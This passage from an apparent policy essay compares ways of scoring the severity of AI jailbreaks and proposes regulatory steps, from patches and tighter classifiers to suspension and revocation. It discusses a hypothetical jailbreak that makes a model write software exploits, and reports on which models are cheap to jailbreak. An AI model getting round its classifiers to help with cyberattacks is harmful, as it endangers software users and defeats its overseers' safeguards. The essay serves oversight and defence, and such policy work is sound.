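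CNAS asks about universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion, and leaves officials to weigh the answers without combining them into a total score. Suppose a university team spends three months developing a prompt that makes a hosted model write exploits for many kinds of software, using flaws that no other model can find. The prompt works only for single answers, because classifiers intervene when the model tries to carry out a whole attack. The team tells only the provider about the prompt.

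| What matters | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the help | Capability gain: 4, the highest score | Unlocks: high |
| Range of tasks | Breadth: high | Universality: medium, because it covers only cybersecurity |
| Length of task | No separate score | Depth: lowest |
| Work needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization: medium | No separate criterion |
| Number of people who can get it | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: lowest |

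On Anthropic's scale, this jailbreak would probably land in the middle. An official using CNAS's criteria would get one alarming answer and two reassuring ones. The methods differ most if the team improves its jailbreak text so that the model completes a long attack alone. CNAS's rating for depth would then go from lowest to highest, while the main change on Anthropic's scale would be a higher rating for ease of weaponization. Depth probably deserves its own score for models that can work through a company network for 15 hours without help. CNAS would also rate the jailbreak as worse if the same text unlocked help with biological weapons, which wouldn't affect the rating on Anthropic's scale because it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

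Both methods treat a jailbreak as less serious if it is secret. That makes sense when only academic researchers know about it, but not when a hostile intelligence service does. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level above the calculated score but never lower it. They can raise it, for example, if no repair is in sight or if the model has revealed a hidden flaw in widely used software. A regulator could also count evidence of use by a state as a reason to raise the level.

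A jailbreak's score also depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The weak point is that the developer measures the capability gain itself. Since weaker models matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison, the jailbreak that took it offline would score CJS-0 on the company's scale, at least for the examples in the Amazon report. That score may be correct, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise models that nobody could break. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals and companies to publish how often they overrule that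 expert. Under a license, where the regulator scores jailbreaks, the provider should have the same right of appeal.

An industry standard for rating jailbreaks may be coming. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed ratings similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the software industry took two decades to learn the value of a common scale.

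### From a patch to revocation

The table below turns CNAS's range of responses into steps a provider could plan for. The levels are Anthropic's, and the deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CJS-1, or a failed monthly check | 14 days, including a retest with new variations | An independent expert reviews the score within 14 days |
| Tighter classifiers | CJS-2, or a patch that fails its retest | 72 hours | The same, and the provider can submit evidence of false positives |
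| Verified users only | CJS-3, or a public CJS-2 jailbreak that tighter classifiers don't stop | 24 hours | An independent panel decides within 7 days |
| Suspension of foreign access | CJS-4, or evidence that attackers are using a CJS-3 jailbreak | 2 hours | The panel reviews every case, and the suspension ends after 30 days unless it agrees to an extension |
| Revocation | Concealment of a failure, or no working repair after 90 days of suspension | 30 days' notice, with foreign access suspended meanwhile if the failure is dangerous | A court |

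The provider would have to comply during an appeal, or it could keep a dangerous model online just by filing one. Tighter classifiers are easy to order because the provider can widen the safety margin for everyone within hours, but it is also easy to forget to loosen them afterwards. Each order should expire when the patch passes its retest, so that programmers don't face extra blocks for a flaw that no longer exists.

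Restricting access to verified users works only if the provider has already verified them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, all with fewer blocks on cyber work than ordinary customers face. The program is meant to loosen safeguards for trusted users, but in an emergency the provider could keep serving them and pause everyone else. If only 20,000 of a million foreign accounts were verified, this would be almost as severe as a suspension, so a provider has a good reason to verify ordinary business customers early.

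Before suspending access, the regulator should check which models attackers would turn to instead. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, compared the cost of jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Suspending a well-protected model does little good if a less protected one offers similar help. If the regulator also treats that help as already available when it scores the severity of jailbreaks, one careless company lowers the scores for everyone else's. The regulator should count only models that it has no power to restrict, such as published open models, and apply the same steps to the careless company.

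Whether these steps would have prevented the shutdown in June depends on what officials believed about the jailbreak. Under the table, it would have required no response if they had accepted Anthropic's measurements, but would have justified a suspension within hours if they had believed that it gave the public the full abilities of Mythos 5. The table can't resolve that factual disagreement. Resolving it takes a team that can reproduce a jailbreak quickly. CNAS proposes a permanent process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce jailbreaks, try variations and run the same attack on other models. With a 48-hour deadline for a first score, the team could have asked Fable 5 to "fix this code" on much harder code over that weekend. Tighter classifiers would have been a reasonable precaution in the meantime.

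### What a suspension cannot undo

Suppose an attacker gets a working exploit for a common web server at 2 a.m. and the provider suspends foreign access at 9 a.m. The exploit will keep working until the server's developers patch the flaw and their customers install the patch. If the attacker is already inside a network, closing the account doesn't remove them. A jailbreak posted online can still be used on similar models, and a laboratory that has collected ten million of the model's answers can keep training on them.

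The provider's logs help most at that point. If they show which flaw the model revealed, the provider can warn the software's makers, and the government can help likely victims defend themselves, as CNAS suggests for more serious cases. A suspension order should therefore stop the routine deletion of logs, including those that customers hold. If logs are kept for only 30 days, a two-month delay like the one in Philadelphia would mean the evidence was deleted before anyone looked for it.
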